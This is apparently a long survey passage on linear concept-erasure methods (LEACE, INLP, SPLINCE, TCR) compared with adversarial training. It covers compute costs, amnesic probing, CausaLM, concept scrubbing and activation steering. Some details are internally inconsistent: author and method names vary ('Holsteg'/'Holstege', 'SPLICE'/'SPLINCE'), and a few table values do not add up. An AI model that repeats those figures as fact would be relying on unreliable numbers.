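Most projection methods ignore the task, which is one reason to expect them to lose accuracy. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add the task to LEACE's optimisation. Their method, which they call SPLICE and later papers call SPLINCE, finds the smallest edit that meets two conditions:

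PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

The edit has to meet two conditions. It must reduce the covariance between the vectors and the concept Z to zero, which is LEACE's condition for removing Z, and it must leave the covariance between the vectors and the task label Y unchanged. Such an edit exists as long as the concept and the task do not share a direction after whitening.

In the example of nurses and surgeons from the discussion of conditional leakage, LEACE maps the gender and profession features (g, m) to (0, m − 0.6g). SPLINCE has to remove the same direction but project onto a different line, so it maps the features to (0.6, 1) × (m − 0.6g) / 0.64.

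| Person | Profession feature after LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| Male nurse | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Average nurse | 0.64 | 1 |

SPLINCE restores the average nurse's original value of 1, which a profession classifier with fixed weights may need. But it multiplies everyone's value by the same factor, so male nurses' values are still four times as high as female nurses'. A classifier retrained on either column could make the same decisions.

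Holsteg and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If two projections remove the same directions, an invertible linear map converts the output of one into the output of the other. A linear or logistic classifier refitted without a penalty on large weights (regularisation) therefore makes the same predictions after both. LEACE, spectral attribute removal and SPLINCE remove the same directions, so they have the same accuracy after such a refit. Using the task label in the projection cannot help in this case, because the removed directions alone determine the loss.

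Given this result, SPLINCE can help in only two cases. It can help when the final layer is refitted with regularisation, because the penalty depends on how large the features are. It can also help when the final layer is not retrained, as is usual when researchers edit a language model. Holsteg and colleagues report that SPLINCE beats the baselines on the biographies and on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes in deciding whom a pronoun refers to.

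Pont and Garth found almost no difference between SPLINCE and LEACE in their October 2026 comparison, which refitted a regularised logistic classifier after each edit. The transformation they ran before LEACE in the results given earlier is their own method, TCR (topological concept representations), which is not a projection. It uses a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units to transform the frozen vectors. During training, logistic probes estimate how well the task can be predicted from the vectors and how much of that would be lost if LEACE erased the concept. The network is trained to reduce this loss, and an ordinary eraser is then applied to its output. TCR can also erase the concept directly.

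The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs, for methods that left less than 10% linear leakage. Waterbirds consists of photographs of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the concept to erase is the background. The mention task comes from Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, and the concept is race. The Jigsaw task is to detect toxic online comments, and the concept is mentions of gender or sexual orientation.

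| Method | Waterbirds | Biographies (surgeons and nurses) | Mention tweets | Jigsaw comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.5 | 78.8 | 39.2 | 53.3 |
| LEACE | 13.7 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 52.6 |
| SPLINCE | 13.7 | 59.0 | 50.5 | 52.6 |
| TCR, then LEACE | 74.5 | 81.6 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| TCR, then SPLINCE | 74.2 | 81.5 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| TCR alone | 71.2 | 86.5 | 55.7 | 57.4 |

The collapse on Waterbirds fits the nurse example. In the training photographs, 95% of the birds appear on their usual background. If both labels were evenly split, LEACE would leave a typical bird with a score of 0.1 on the bird feature and a bird on the wrong background with 1.9, so a little noise could make the classifier mislabel typical birds. In the real data, 77% are land birds, so this is only a likely mechanism.

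Pont and Garth report an average gain of 21.9 points across all the erasers. Most of it comes from two datasets, Waterbirds (53.9 points) and the biographies (21.3 points). The gain on each of the other two was about 6 points. The gain also depends on how strongly the task and the concept are correlated in the data. On the Jigsaw comments, TCR was level with the best existing eraser when the two were unrelated, and up to 7.3 points ahead when they agreed 80% of the time.

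So a transformation that uses the task label can recover the accuracy that projection loses, but a projection that uses the label mostly cannot. TCR succeeds by doing part of what adversarial training does. It learns a nonlinear map, keeps refitting probes for the concept and rewards the map for preserving the task. It works on frozen vectors, so it is a post-hoc method by the usual definition. Pont and Garth did not include an adversarially trained model, so their results do not show whether TCR followed by a projection would match the tuned adversaries on the tweets.

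## Compute and tuning cost

The adversaries that gave the best results on the tweets also took the longest to train. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues timed several methods on a machine with two NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics cards and a 16-core processor. They give each time as a multiple of the time for an ordinary classifier, which was 35 seconds on the tweets and 16 minutes on the biographies. Converted to minutes, the times are:

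| Method | Tweets | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.6 | 16 |
| INLP | 8 (14.0×) | 101 (6.3×) |
| Single adversary | 21 (36.1×) | 21 (1.3×) |
| Three diverse adversaries | 64 (109.4×) | 38 (2.4×) |
| Balanced training | 0.5 (0.8×) | 11 (0.7×) |

Balanced training, which discards or reweights examples, was the only approach faster than ordinary training.

The encoder was frozen in every row, so adversarial training changed only a small network on top of it. Training was slow on the tweets because it needed many passes through the data. For every pass of the main model, Han and colleagues trained the adversary for 60 passes, which helps it keep up with the main model, and kept the version that did best on the development data. The main model had up to 100 passes, so a single adversary could have up to 6,000 and an ensemble of three up to 18,000 in total.

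Training times on the biographies do not fit this pattern. A single adversary added 20 minutes to a run on 100,000 tweets but only 5 minutes to a run on 257,000 biographies. It must have trained much less on the biographies, although the paper describes the settings only as similar. A weaker adversary may partly explain why adversarial training narrowed the TPR gap less on the biographies.

INLP took more than twice as long as training with three adversaries on the biographies, so projection is not always faster when the encoder is frozen. INLP's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples. When Han and colleagues balanced the data by discarding examples, they kept about 40% of the tweets and 14% of the biographies, and INLP's time fell to 45% and 21% of the original, respectively.

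### An estimate of the operations

None of these papers timed LEACE against adversarial training, so the estimates below roughly compare the number of arithmetic operations each needs. They count one multiplication plus one addition as one operation, and assume n = 250,000 biographies and vectors of d = 768 numbers, the size that BERT produces.

**LEACE** needs the covariance matrix of the vectors, which takes d² operations per biography, or nd² = 0.15 trillion in total. The covariances between the vectors and the labels add less than a billion. Decomposing the covariance matrix to get the whitening matrix takes roughly 10d³ operations, or 0.005 trillion. The number of operations therefore grows as nd² + d³, and the first term is much larger when there are many more examples than dimensions.

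LEACE can also process the data as a stream, adding each batch's contribution to running totals and then discarding the vectors. At four bytes per number, the covariance matrix takes 2.4 MB, compared with 768 MB for all the vectors.

**INLP** trains one classifier per round. Ravfogel and colleagues used 100 rounds on the biographies for word counts, 150 for summed word vectors and 300 for BERT. Fitting a linear classifier takes about 2·n·d operations per pass through the data, so 300 classifiers with 100 passes each take 12 trillion. The published procedure also recomputes the projection after each round and multiplies every vector by it. The multiplication takes n·d² operations per round, as many as LEACE's entire covariance calculation, and brings the total to about 57 trillion.

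Much of this computation is avoidable. A program could subtract only the newest direction from each vector, which takes 2·n·d operations per round. If it also fitted each classifier on one randomly chosen profession, as the 2020 experiments did, each classifier would be trained on about 9,000 biographies on average. The total would then be about half a trillion operations, only three or four times as many as LEACE requires.

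**R-LACE** has to project its matrix back onto the Fantope after every update, which requires an eigendecomposition of a d × d matrix. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 50,000 iterations on GloVe vectors. The same number of iterations with 768 dimensions would take about 230 trillion operations, plus about 2 trillion for retraining the classifier to convergence every 1,000 batches. The number of examples hardly affects the total, because each iteration uses a small batch.

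*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* compresses the biography vectors to 300 dimensions, which cuts the computation for each eigendecomposition by a factor of about 17. It also fits R-LACE on only the first 100,000 biographies "for efficiency reasons".

Adversarial fine-tuning runs a forward and a backward pass through the encoder for every biography. Each of BERT's 12 layers multiplies every token's vector by weight matrices that together have about 12d² entries. The median biography has 72 tokens, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the total is about 31,000d² operations per biography, compared with d² for LEACE. The adversarial run in the 2022 R-LACE paper, with 30,000 batches of ten biographies, would therefore take about 5,500 trillion operations.

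| Step | Growth | Estimated operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | nd² + d³ | 0.15 |
| INLP as published, 300 rounds | rounds × (passes × nd + nd²) | 57 |
| R-LACE, 50,000 iterations | iterations × d³ | 230 |
| Computing the vectors once with frozen BERT | n × tokens × layers × d² | 1,500 |
| One adversarial fine-tuning run | passes × n × tokens × layers × d² | 5,500 |

Every projection method needs the vectors before it can start, and computing them (the fourth row) takes far more operations than any of the three projection methods. For someone who erases one concept from one model, the choice of projection method therefore makes little difference to the total number of operations. The counts do not translate directly into time, because a graphics card runs the large multiplications inside BERT much faster per operation than it runs an eigendecomposition.

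*LEACE* reports that its method was "around 2 orders of magnitude faster" than R-LACE on the last layer of frozen BERT, using the biographies. The paper gives no hardware, run times or number of R-LACE iterations. By the estimates above, the ratio is about 1,500 if both methods work on 768 dimensions, and about 90 if R-LACE works on 300 while LEACE works on all 768. The claim is plausible, but the speedup depends on how long R-LACE runs.

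### What has to be repeated

One run with gradient reversal takes little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, because the adversary is tiny compared with the encoder and shares its backward pass. For a developer who has to fine-tune the encoder anyway, most of the extra compute goes into repeating the run to find a good λ.

Adversarial training with ten values of λ takes about 55,000 trillion operations. Fine-tuning once without an adversary, computing the vectors and applying LEACE takes about 7,000 trillion, roughly one-eighth as many. This difference is far smaller than the 36,000-fold difference between one adversarial run and the LEACE edit alone. If a developer can use the pretrained encoder without fine-tuning, the ten adversarial runs take about 36 times as many operations as projection.

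Projection methods save more computation with each additional concept. To remove age as well as gender in a separate model, adversarial training has to repeat both the fine-tuning and the search. INLP and R-LACE run their loops again but reuse the stored vectors. LEACE also reuses the covariance matrix of the vectors and the whitening matrix, since neither depends on the concept. It needs only the covariances between the vectors and the new labels, which take less than half a billion operations to compute. All of these methods have to start again if the encoder changes.

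A λ that works in one setting may be useless in another. Han and colleagues found that the best λ was about 0.8 on the tweets and about 0.005 on the biographies. When they reweighted the biographies to balance them, the best λ for the diverse adversaries fell to 10⁻⁵. They had to search between 10⁻⁸ and 10² on that dataset.

λ is only one of the settings. They also searched over the adversary's size (64 to 1,024 hidden units), the number of adversaries (one to eight) and the weight on the difference loss (10⁻⁵ to 10⁵). The best weight was about 5,000 on the tweets and 100 on the biographies.

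The times in the first table are averages for single runs with the adversary's own settings fixed, so they exclude this search. On the tweets, one run with the diverse adversaries takes 64 minutes, compared with 35 seconds for the ordinary classifier. Trying ten values of λ would therefore take almost 11 hours, and trying every combination of ten values of λ and ten difference weights would take more than four days.

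INLP takes less compute to tune than adversarial training because its main setting is the number of rounds. A 300-round run includes every shorter run, so one run produces the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The developer only has to refit the final classifier at each point they want to compare. But Han and colleagues found that the random seed strongly affected the best number of rounds, so they chose it again for every run.

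Choosing the stopping point also takes judgement. The usual rule for INLP is reportedly to pick by hand a round at which fairness has improved greatly and accuracy has barely suffered. The original adversarial papers use slightly different rules that depend on the task.

R-LACE needs a separate run for each number of dimensions to remove, because that number is part of the constraint on the projection. Ravfogel and colleagues tried removing up to 100 dimensions on the biographies. In their experiments, removing one dimension was enough for an attribute with two values, so a developer can usually stop after the first run. R-LACE also has a learning rate and a weight decay to tune.

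The LEACE formula has no hyperparameters to tune. This makes it a convenient baseline, because a poor hyperparameter search can't weaken it. But developers can't adjust it to accept some leakage in exchange for higher accuracy, as they can with λ or the number of INLP rounds.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

Researchers may want to remove a concept from every layer of a language model, so that later layers cannot recover it from what an earlier edit left behind. They cannot fit all the edits in a single pass over the original model, because editing one layer changes the vectors that reach the next. Each edit has to be fitted on vectors computed with the earlier edits in place.

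*LEACE* fits its edits one layer at a time, in order. It runs all the text through a layer, fits the edit, applies it, and passes the edited vectors to the next layer. The paper fitted its edits on about 4.2 million tokens per model, and storing the vectors between layers took up to 500 GB of memory or disk.

The alternative is to store no vectors and rerun the model from the beginning for each layer. Fitting the edit at layer 10 then requires running the first ten layers again. For a model with 32 layers, this takes 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 passes through a layer, compared with 32 when the program stores the vectors. The compute grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, so a model with 64 layers would need 2,080 passes.

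In this unusual case, LEACE still needs storage or repeated work even though it can process data as a stream. The running totals for each layer are small, but the program cannot start computing them until it has finished the previous layer.

Using INLP at every layer would require a separate training loop for each one. *LEACE* repeated an earlier experiment on part of speech in BERT that edits one layer at a time. INLP ran for 20 rounds at each layer, and each round trained a classifier for 18 part-of-speech categories. The LEACE method needed one fit per layer. After INLP, a linear classifier could still recover some of the part-of-speech information.

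Adversarial training has no equally direct counterpart. A developer could attach an adversary to every layer and train them all together, but would have to train each one enough to keep up with changes in its layer and also tune its weight in the objective.

### Costs after fitting

Adversarial training adds no compute at inference, because the developer discards the adversary after training. Han and colleagues found that all the methods they compared, including INLP, had about the same inference time.

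Even a separate LEACE edit at every layer adds very little compute. For a concept with two values, each edit takes about 1,500 operations per token, compared with about 7 million for the rest of a BERT layer. The advantage of adversarial training at this stage is therefore negligible over linear edits but can be substantial over nonlinear ones.

A nonlinear eraser can lose part of the saving in compute. MANCE, which keeps its edits close to the surface on which natural vectors lie, searches again in every round for each vector's nearest neighbours among the original vectors. Comparing all pairs takes n²d operations for n vectors of dimension d. With 7,200 vectors, that is about 0.04 trillion per round. With 250,000 biographies it would be 48 trillion, almost as much as the whole published INLP procedure. An approximate neighbour search would reduce this, possibly with some loss of accuracy.

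Retraining the small network that guides the edits takes extra compute, so Avitan and colleagues retrain it only every eight rounds. They report that the same relative limit on the step size works across settings, which avoids some tuning.

After fitting, editing a new input with the algorithm as written requires the saved networks, the original vectors and a new neighbour search in every round, whereas LEACE needs only a fixed matrix and a mean. Fitting the algorithm is still easier to repeat than adversarial fine-tuning, because each attempt starts from the same stored vectors and leaves the encoder unchanged.

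## Why interpretability research moved to projection

For fairness or privacy, a developer wants a model that lacks the attribute, and either approach can produce one. Interpretability researchers want to know whether an existing model uses the attribute to make its predictions, so they remove it and check whether the model's behaviour changes. This test works only if the removal leaves the rest of the model unchanged, but adversarial training updates the encoder's weights.

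Suppose a trained classifier recognises nurses partly by gender and partly by other words in the biography, and is right 90% of the time. If a researcher uses projection to remove gender from its vectors and accuracy falls to 70%, the classifier was relying on gender. If the researcher instead retrains the encoder against an adversary, the new encoder may learn to use mentions of hospital wards, and accuracy may return to 88%. That result shows that some classifier can do the task nearly as well without gender, but it provides little information about the original classifier, which the researcher set out to study.

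### Amnesic probing

The standard tool before 2020 was the probe. A probe that can predict part of speech from a model's vectors shows that they contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the information and measuring how much the model's performance drops. They rejected gradient reversal because it would have changed the model whose behaviour they wanted to study, and because Elazar and Goldberg had already found that it leaves some of the information behind.

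They used INLP, which three of the same researchers had just helped to develop, and applied it to BERT, which predicts words from their context. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute BERT's vectors for 100,000 words whose grammatical properties are known.
2. Run INLP on the vectors until a linear classifier for the property scores within one point of the majority baseline.
3. Pass the edited vectors to BERT's own word-prediction layer, unchanged, and record how often it still predicts the right word.
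4. Repeat step 3 after removing the same number of randomly chosen directions.

The fourth step is a control that deletes random directions, since deleting hundreds of dimensions would hurt almost any model. If this does as much damage as deleting the directions INLP finds, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property.

The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict, so they start at 94%. A dependency label is a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions.

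| Property | Dimensions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word prediction before | After random removal | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
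| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt prediction. Six properties is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase results alone show that a model can carry information that its last layer does not use.

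The part-of-speech result is the most convincing of the positive ones, because INLP did far more damage than the control. Elazar and colleagues found that when BERT had to guess a hidden word from context, removing part of speech cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT predicted words such as "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Out of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it replaced 200 with nouns or verbs before the edit and 3,982 afterwards, as one would expect if the edit had removed information about word classes.

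The dependency result is much weaker than the 87-point fall in accuracy suggests, because randomly removing 738 dimensions lowered accuracy by 82 points. When the words were masked, INLP's 20 rounds of 41 directions each added up to 820 directions, more than BERT has dimensions, and accuracy was 4.67% for both INLP and the control. Under the test's rule, that run gives no evidence either way.

A second control tests whether INLP removed only the intended property. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct label as an extra input and retrained the prediction layer. For part of speech with 12 classes, accuracy returned to 97%. For dependency labels it reached only 74%, so INLP had removed other things too. The 97% slightly overstates the recovery, since the same retraining improved the untouched model by three or four points.

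### The adversarial alternative: CausaLM

A month before amnesic probing appeared, *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) proposed using adversarial training to answer the same kind of question. The method fine-tunes a copy of the language model with an adversary that tries to predict the concept, then trains a new classifier on the copy's vectors. The estimated effect of the concept is the difference between this classifier's prediction for a text and the original model's.

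The extra training can protect information that correlates with the deleted concept, which INLP cannot do. If gender correlates with profession, deleting gender also deletes some of the information about profession. The researcher can add a second task that trains the copy to keep information about profession, provided that they have thought to protect it and have labels for it. They choose the tasks using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The procedure also produces a model without the concept, which could help reduce bias.

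The adversarially retrained copy of a model differs from the original in every weight and has its own classifier, so a change in prediction may come from the missing concept or from the retraining.

Checking which estimates are right requires knowing the true effect. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. For example, an edit might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but keep the description of a rude waiter. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. When a model predicts star ratings for both versions of a review, the difference between its two predictions is the true effect of the edit on that model.

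CEBaB scores CausaLM and INLP on this task. The table gives the errors for models that predict one to five stars, averaged over five runs. The direction error is the cosine distance between the estimated and the true change in the model's output probabilities, where 0 is perfect and a random guess scores 1. The size error compares only the sizes of the two changes. The baseline finds another real review with the desired aspect labels and uses the model's prediction for it.

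| Model | Direction: CausaLM | Direction: INLP | Direction: baseline | Size: CausaLM | Size: INLP | Size: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

INLP did better than CausaLM on direction for BERT, RoBERTa and the LSTM. CausaLM did better for GPT-2, where INLP was no better than a random guess. The same method won for each model when the models predicted two or three classes instead of five, so INLP won nine of the twelve comparisons on direction.

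Both methods do poorly on size with five classes. For BERT, random probability vectors have a size error of 0.67, about the same as CausaLM's and lower than INLP's. Of the two methods' eight size errors in the table, only INLP's on the LSTM is lower than the random vectors' error, and only slightly.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP did comparatively well because it works on the original model, as the baseline does, while CausaLM trains a new one. That is plausible, but the benchmark puts both methods at a disadvantage because they can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, and about 39% of CEBaB's edit pairs instead swap a positive opinion for a negative one. CausaLM also used a λ of 0.1 for every model, whereas the adversarial papers discussed earlier needed very different values for different tasks.

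The benchmark also does not show that training a second model is a mistake in principle. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second model to imitate the original, both on ordinary texts and on texts that approximate edited versions of them. CausaLM does not train its copy to do this. The proxy needs pairs of edited texts, which most datasets lack.

### How collateral damage inflates the estimate

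When a researcher edits a vector and the model gets worse, the drop reflects the loss of both the concept and anything else the edit disturbed. A method that disturbs more will therefore make the concept look more important. Removing random directions as a control corrects for only part of this, because it measures the damage from an arbitrary deletion of the same size. INLP's directions are not arbitrary, and Kumar and colleagues showed that they can carry useful features that correlate with the concept.

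*LEACE* reran the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. The data had 18 parts of speech, so removing 17 directions was enough to make the average representation the same for each one, and LEACE removed 17. INLP removed 360, nearly half of BERT's dimensions, without fully erasing part-of-speech information.

The two methods also gave different results for where the information matters most. The experiment edits one layer at a time and runs the rest as usual. With INLP, editing layer 6 damaged word prediction most. With LEACE, the damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. A researcher who used only INLP would have concluded that BERT uses grammatical information mainly in its middle layers.

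However, Elazar and colleagues had used INLP on the same version of BERT, also with visible words, and found the largest effect at layer 11, where accuracy fell by 41 points. Their plots subtract the damage done by removing an equal number of random directions. The rerun compared both methods with a random removal of 18 dimensions, which is a fair control for LEACE but far too small for INLP, which removes many more. The two studies also used different part-of-speech categories and stopping rules. The rerun's peak at layer 6 may therefore partly reflect how many dimensions BERT can lose at each layer without harm, and the original study may have corrected for this by using a control of the right size. LEACE needs much less of this correction, which is the argument for using it here.

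### Scrubbing every layer

Another weakness of editing one layer is that later layers can rebuild what the edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech at any of BERT's first seven layers, a probe on the layers above still came within 6 to 13 points of its usual accuracy. A small effect on word prediction might therefore mean either that the model does not need the concept or that it recovered the concept from context.

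Erasing the concept at every layer prevents at least the linear part of this recovery. According to *LEACE*, INLP is too destructive for this, and a model edited with it at several layers produces gibberish. Because the LEACE method changes representations so little, the paper could apply it to the input of every layer in seven language models, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. The concept was again part of speech, with labels from an automatic tagger. For comparison, the paper also scrubbed the models with spectral attribute removal (SAL) and removed random subspaces of the same size.

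The table gives the average number of bits each model needs to encode one byte of text. Better predictions need fewer bits. The last column is the figure for guessing each word fragment from its overall frequency, with no context.

| Model | Unedited | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
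| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions did almost nothing, so these models depend on the directions that encode part of speech. The measured size of that dependence varies with the erasure method. For LLaMA 7B, LEACE raises the loss by 1.04 bits and SAL raises it by 2.55. Both make part of speech linearly unreadable, so losing the concept cannot explain the difference. The *LEACE* paper attributes it to collateral damage from SAL, and notes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the causal effect.

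The choice between projections matters most in interpretability experiments, where nothing is refitted after the edit. Holstege and colleagues proved that refitting an unregularised linear classifier cancels any difference between projections that remove the same directions. Without refitting, the next layer keeps fixed weights that were trained on unedited vectors, so it matters where the edit moves the vectors. SAL omits both the correction for correlated features and the constant term that preserves the mean.

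The same argument applies to the LEACE column, where three of the four Pythia models did worse than a guess from word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still retain information about which words are common. Some of the damage in those models therefore probably also comes from losing other information, and the figures are better read as upper bounds on what part of speech contributes.

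### Did projection displace adversarial training?

Adversarial training and projection entered interpretability research at nearly the same time. CausaLM, which used adversarial training, and amnesic probing, which used projection, appeared within about a month of each other. Researchers came to favor projection because it leaves the model under study intact.

The newest work on erasing concepts from a network's vectors does mostly ignore adversarial encoders. Here are the competing methods in four papers from 2025 and 2026:

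| Paper | Methods it compares with | Adversarially trained encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025 | FaRM, KRaM | No |
| Akbari and colleagues, 2025 | AdS, KRaM and others | Yes (AdS) |
| Avitan and colleagues, 2026 | INLP, LEACE (with and without a covariance step), IGBP, Obliviator | No |
| Pont and Garth, 2026 | Seven post-hoc methods, including INLP, R-LACE and LEACE | No |

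Four papers is a small sample, and all four propose post-hoc methods, so they have a reason to compare against other post-hoc methods. The sample still supports the modest claim that a new erasure method can now be published without being tested against an adversarially trained encoder.

Some of the reasons these researchers give are practical. Saillenfest and Lemberger point out that retraining a whole model often costs too much, or is impossible because its owner does not release the weights. They also assume that the eventual task is unknown, so there is no task loss to train with. Interpretability experiments that put the edited vector back into the model also need an eraser whose output the next layer can accept. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator may not meet this requirement, because it can return a vector of a different length.

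Researchers outside the erasure literature now use existing projection methods in their own work. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses LEACE to remove the distinction between politically sensitive and other content from language models. *C²U in RAG* (2026), which studies how to make systems that look up documents forget a concept, includes INLP and LEACE among its baselines and fits each on 400 labelled examples per test unit.

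Adversarial training remains in use where the aim is to change a model. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tuned gradient reversal for a recruitment model in 2026, and researchers working on private representations still train encoders against adversaries. In image generation, where erasing a concept means stopping the model from generating it, adversarial methods are standard baselines. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares its method with 15 others on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and two of them, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, train against attacks. Neither is among the 11 methods it tests on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.

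*BARRIER* (2026) shows why they stay in the comparison. It tested whether three kinds of attack could make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nudity after erasure. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Method | Attack UD | Attack RAB | Attack CCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 90.3 | 90.5 | 94.7 |
| AdvUnlearn (adversarial) | 3.4 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| STEREO (adversarial) | 4.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
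| BARRIER (not adversarial) | 37.9 | 16.8 | 13.7 |

STEREO resisted all three attacks better than BARRIER. AdvUnlearn resisted two of them better than BARRIER but failed badly on the third, much as an encoder can defeat the adversary it was trained against and still leak the attribute to another classifier. However, the adversary in these methods searches for an input that brings the concept back, while an adversary for gender or race tries to predict the attribute from the vector, so these results do not apply directly to the biographies or the tweets.

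### Steering is the same operation

Projection has also spread under another name. Activation steering controls what a language model or image generator produces by changing its internal vectors while it runs. The usual steering vector s is the average vector for text with a concept minus the average for text without it. To suppress the concept, engineers scale s to length 1 and remove that direction from each internal vector h:

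f(h) = h − (h·s)s

This is the mean projection described earlier. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that it coincides with LEACE when the vectors have zero mean and their features are uncorrelated with equal variance. The paper summarizes this by calling standard steering a special case of LEACE, which is true only under that condition. Real activations rarely meet it, so ordinary steering usually makes the concept linearly unreadable but changes the activations more than necessary.

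They extend the formula to swapping a concept for its opposite by subtracting twice as much:

r(x) = x − 2W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

In the two-dimensional example from the section on projection, LEACE-Switch sends the women's mean (1, 0) to the men's mean (−1, 0). It sends a typical vector (2, 2) to (0, 2), while the plain steering version, which subtracts twice the component along s, sends it to (−2, 2). Both methods swap the means, but LEACE-Switch moves this vector half as far.

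### The case for going back to training

An edited vector may be unlike anything the model normally produces. The layers above the edit were trained only on natural vectors, so their response to an unnatural one can be arbitrary. Accuracy might then drop because the input was strange, even if the model did not need the concept. Abraham and colleagues warn that methods that alter hidden states tend to produce implausible ones unless researchers control them carefully.

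The leakage results of Avitan and colleagues fit this worry, since edits that stayed near the surface where natural vectors lie removed more of the concept under the same limit on damage. But Avitan and colleagues measured removal by how much information probes could still recover from the edited vectors, which doesn't show how a language model behaves when it continues from them.

In adversarial fine-tuning, the upper layers keep learning while the lower ones change, so a CausaLM-style copy never has to process vectors unlike those it was trained on. The copy is a different model, though, so a researcher who wants to study the original has to accept that its upper layers may receive unfamiliar vectors after projection.

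*LEACE* leaves the second option open. It asks for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech that check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Its fallback is to change how the model is trained, and its examples include work by Edwards and Storkey and by Elazar and Goldberg. It also proposes combining the two approaches by scrubbing the concept at every layer during training, so that the network has to learn its task without linear access to the concept. Gradient descent might get around this constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly, which the paper leaves to future experiments to test.
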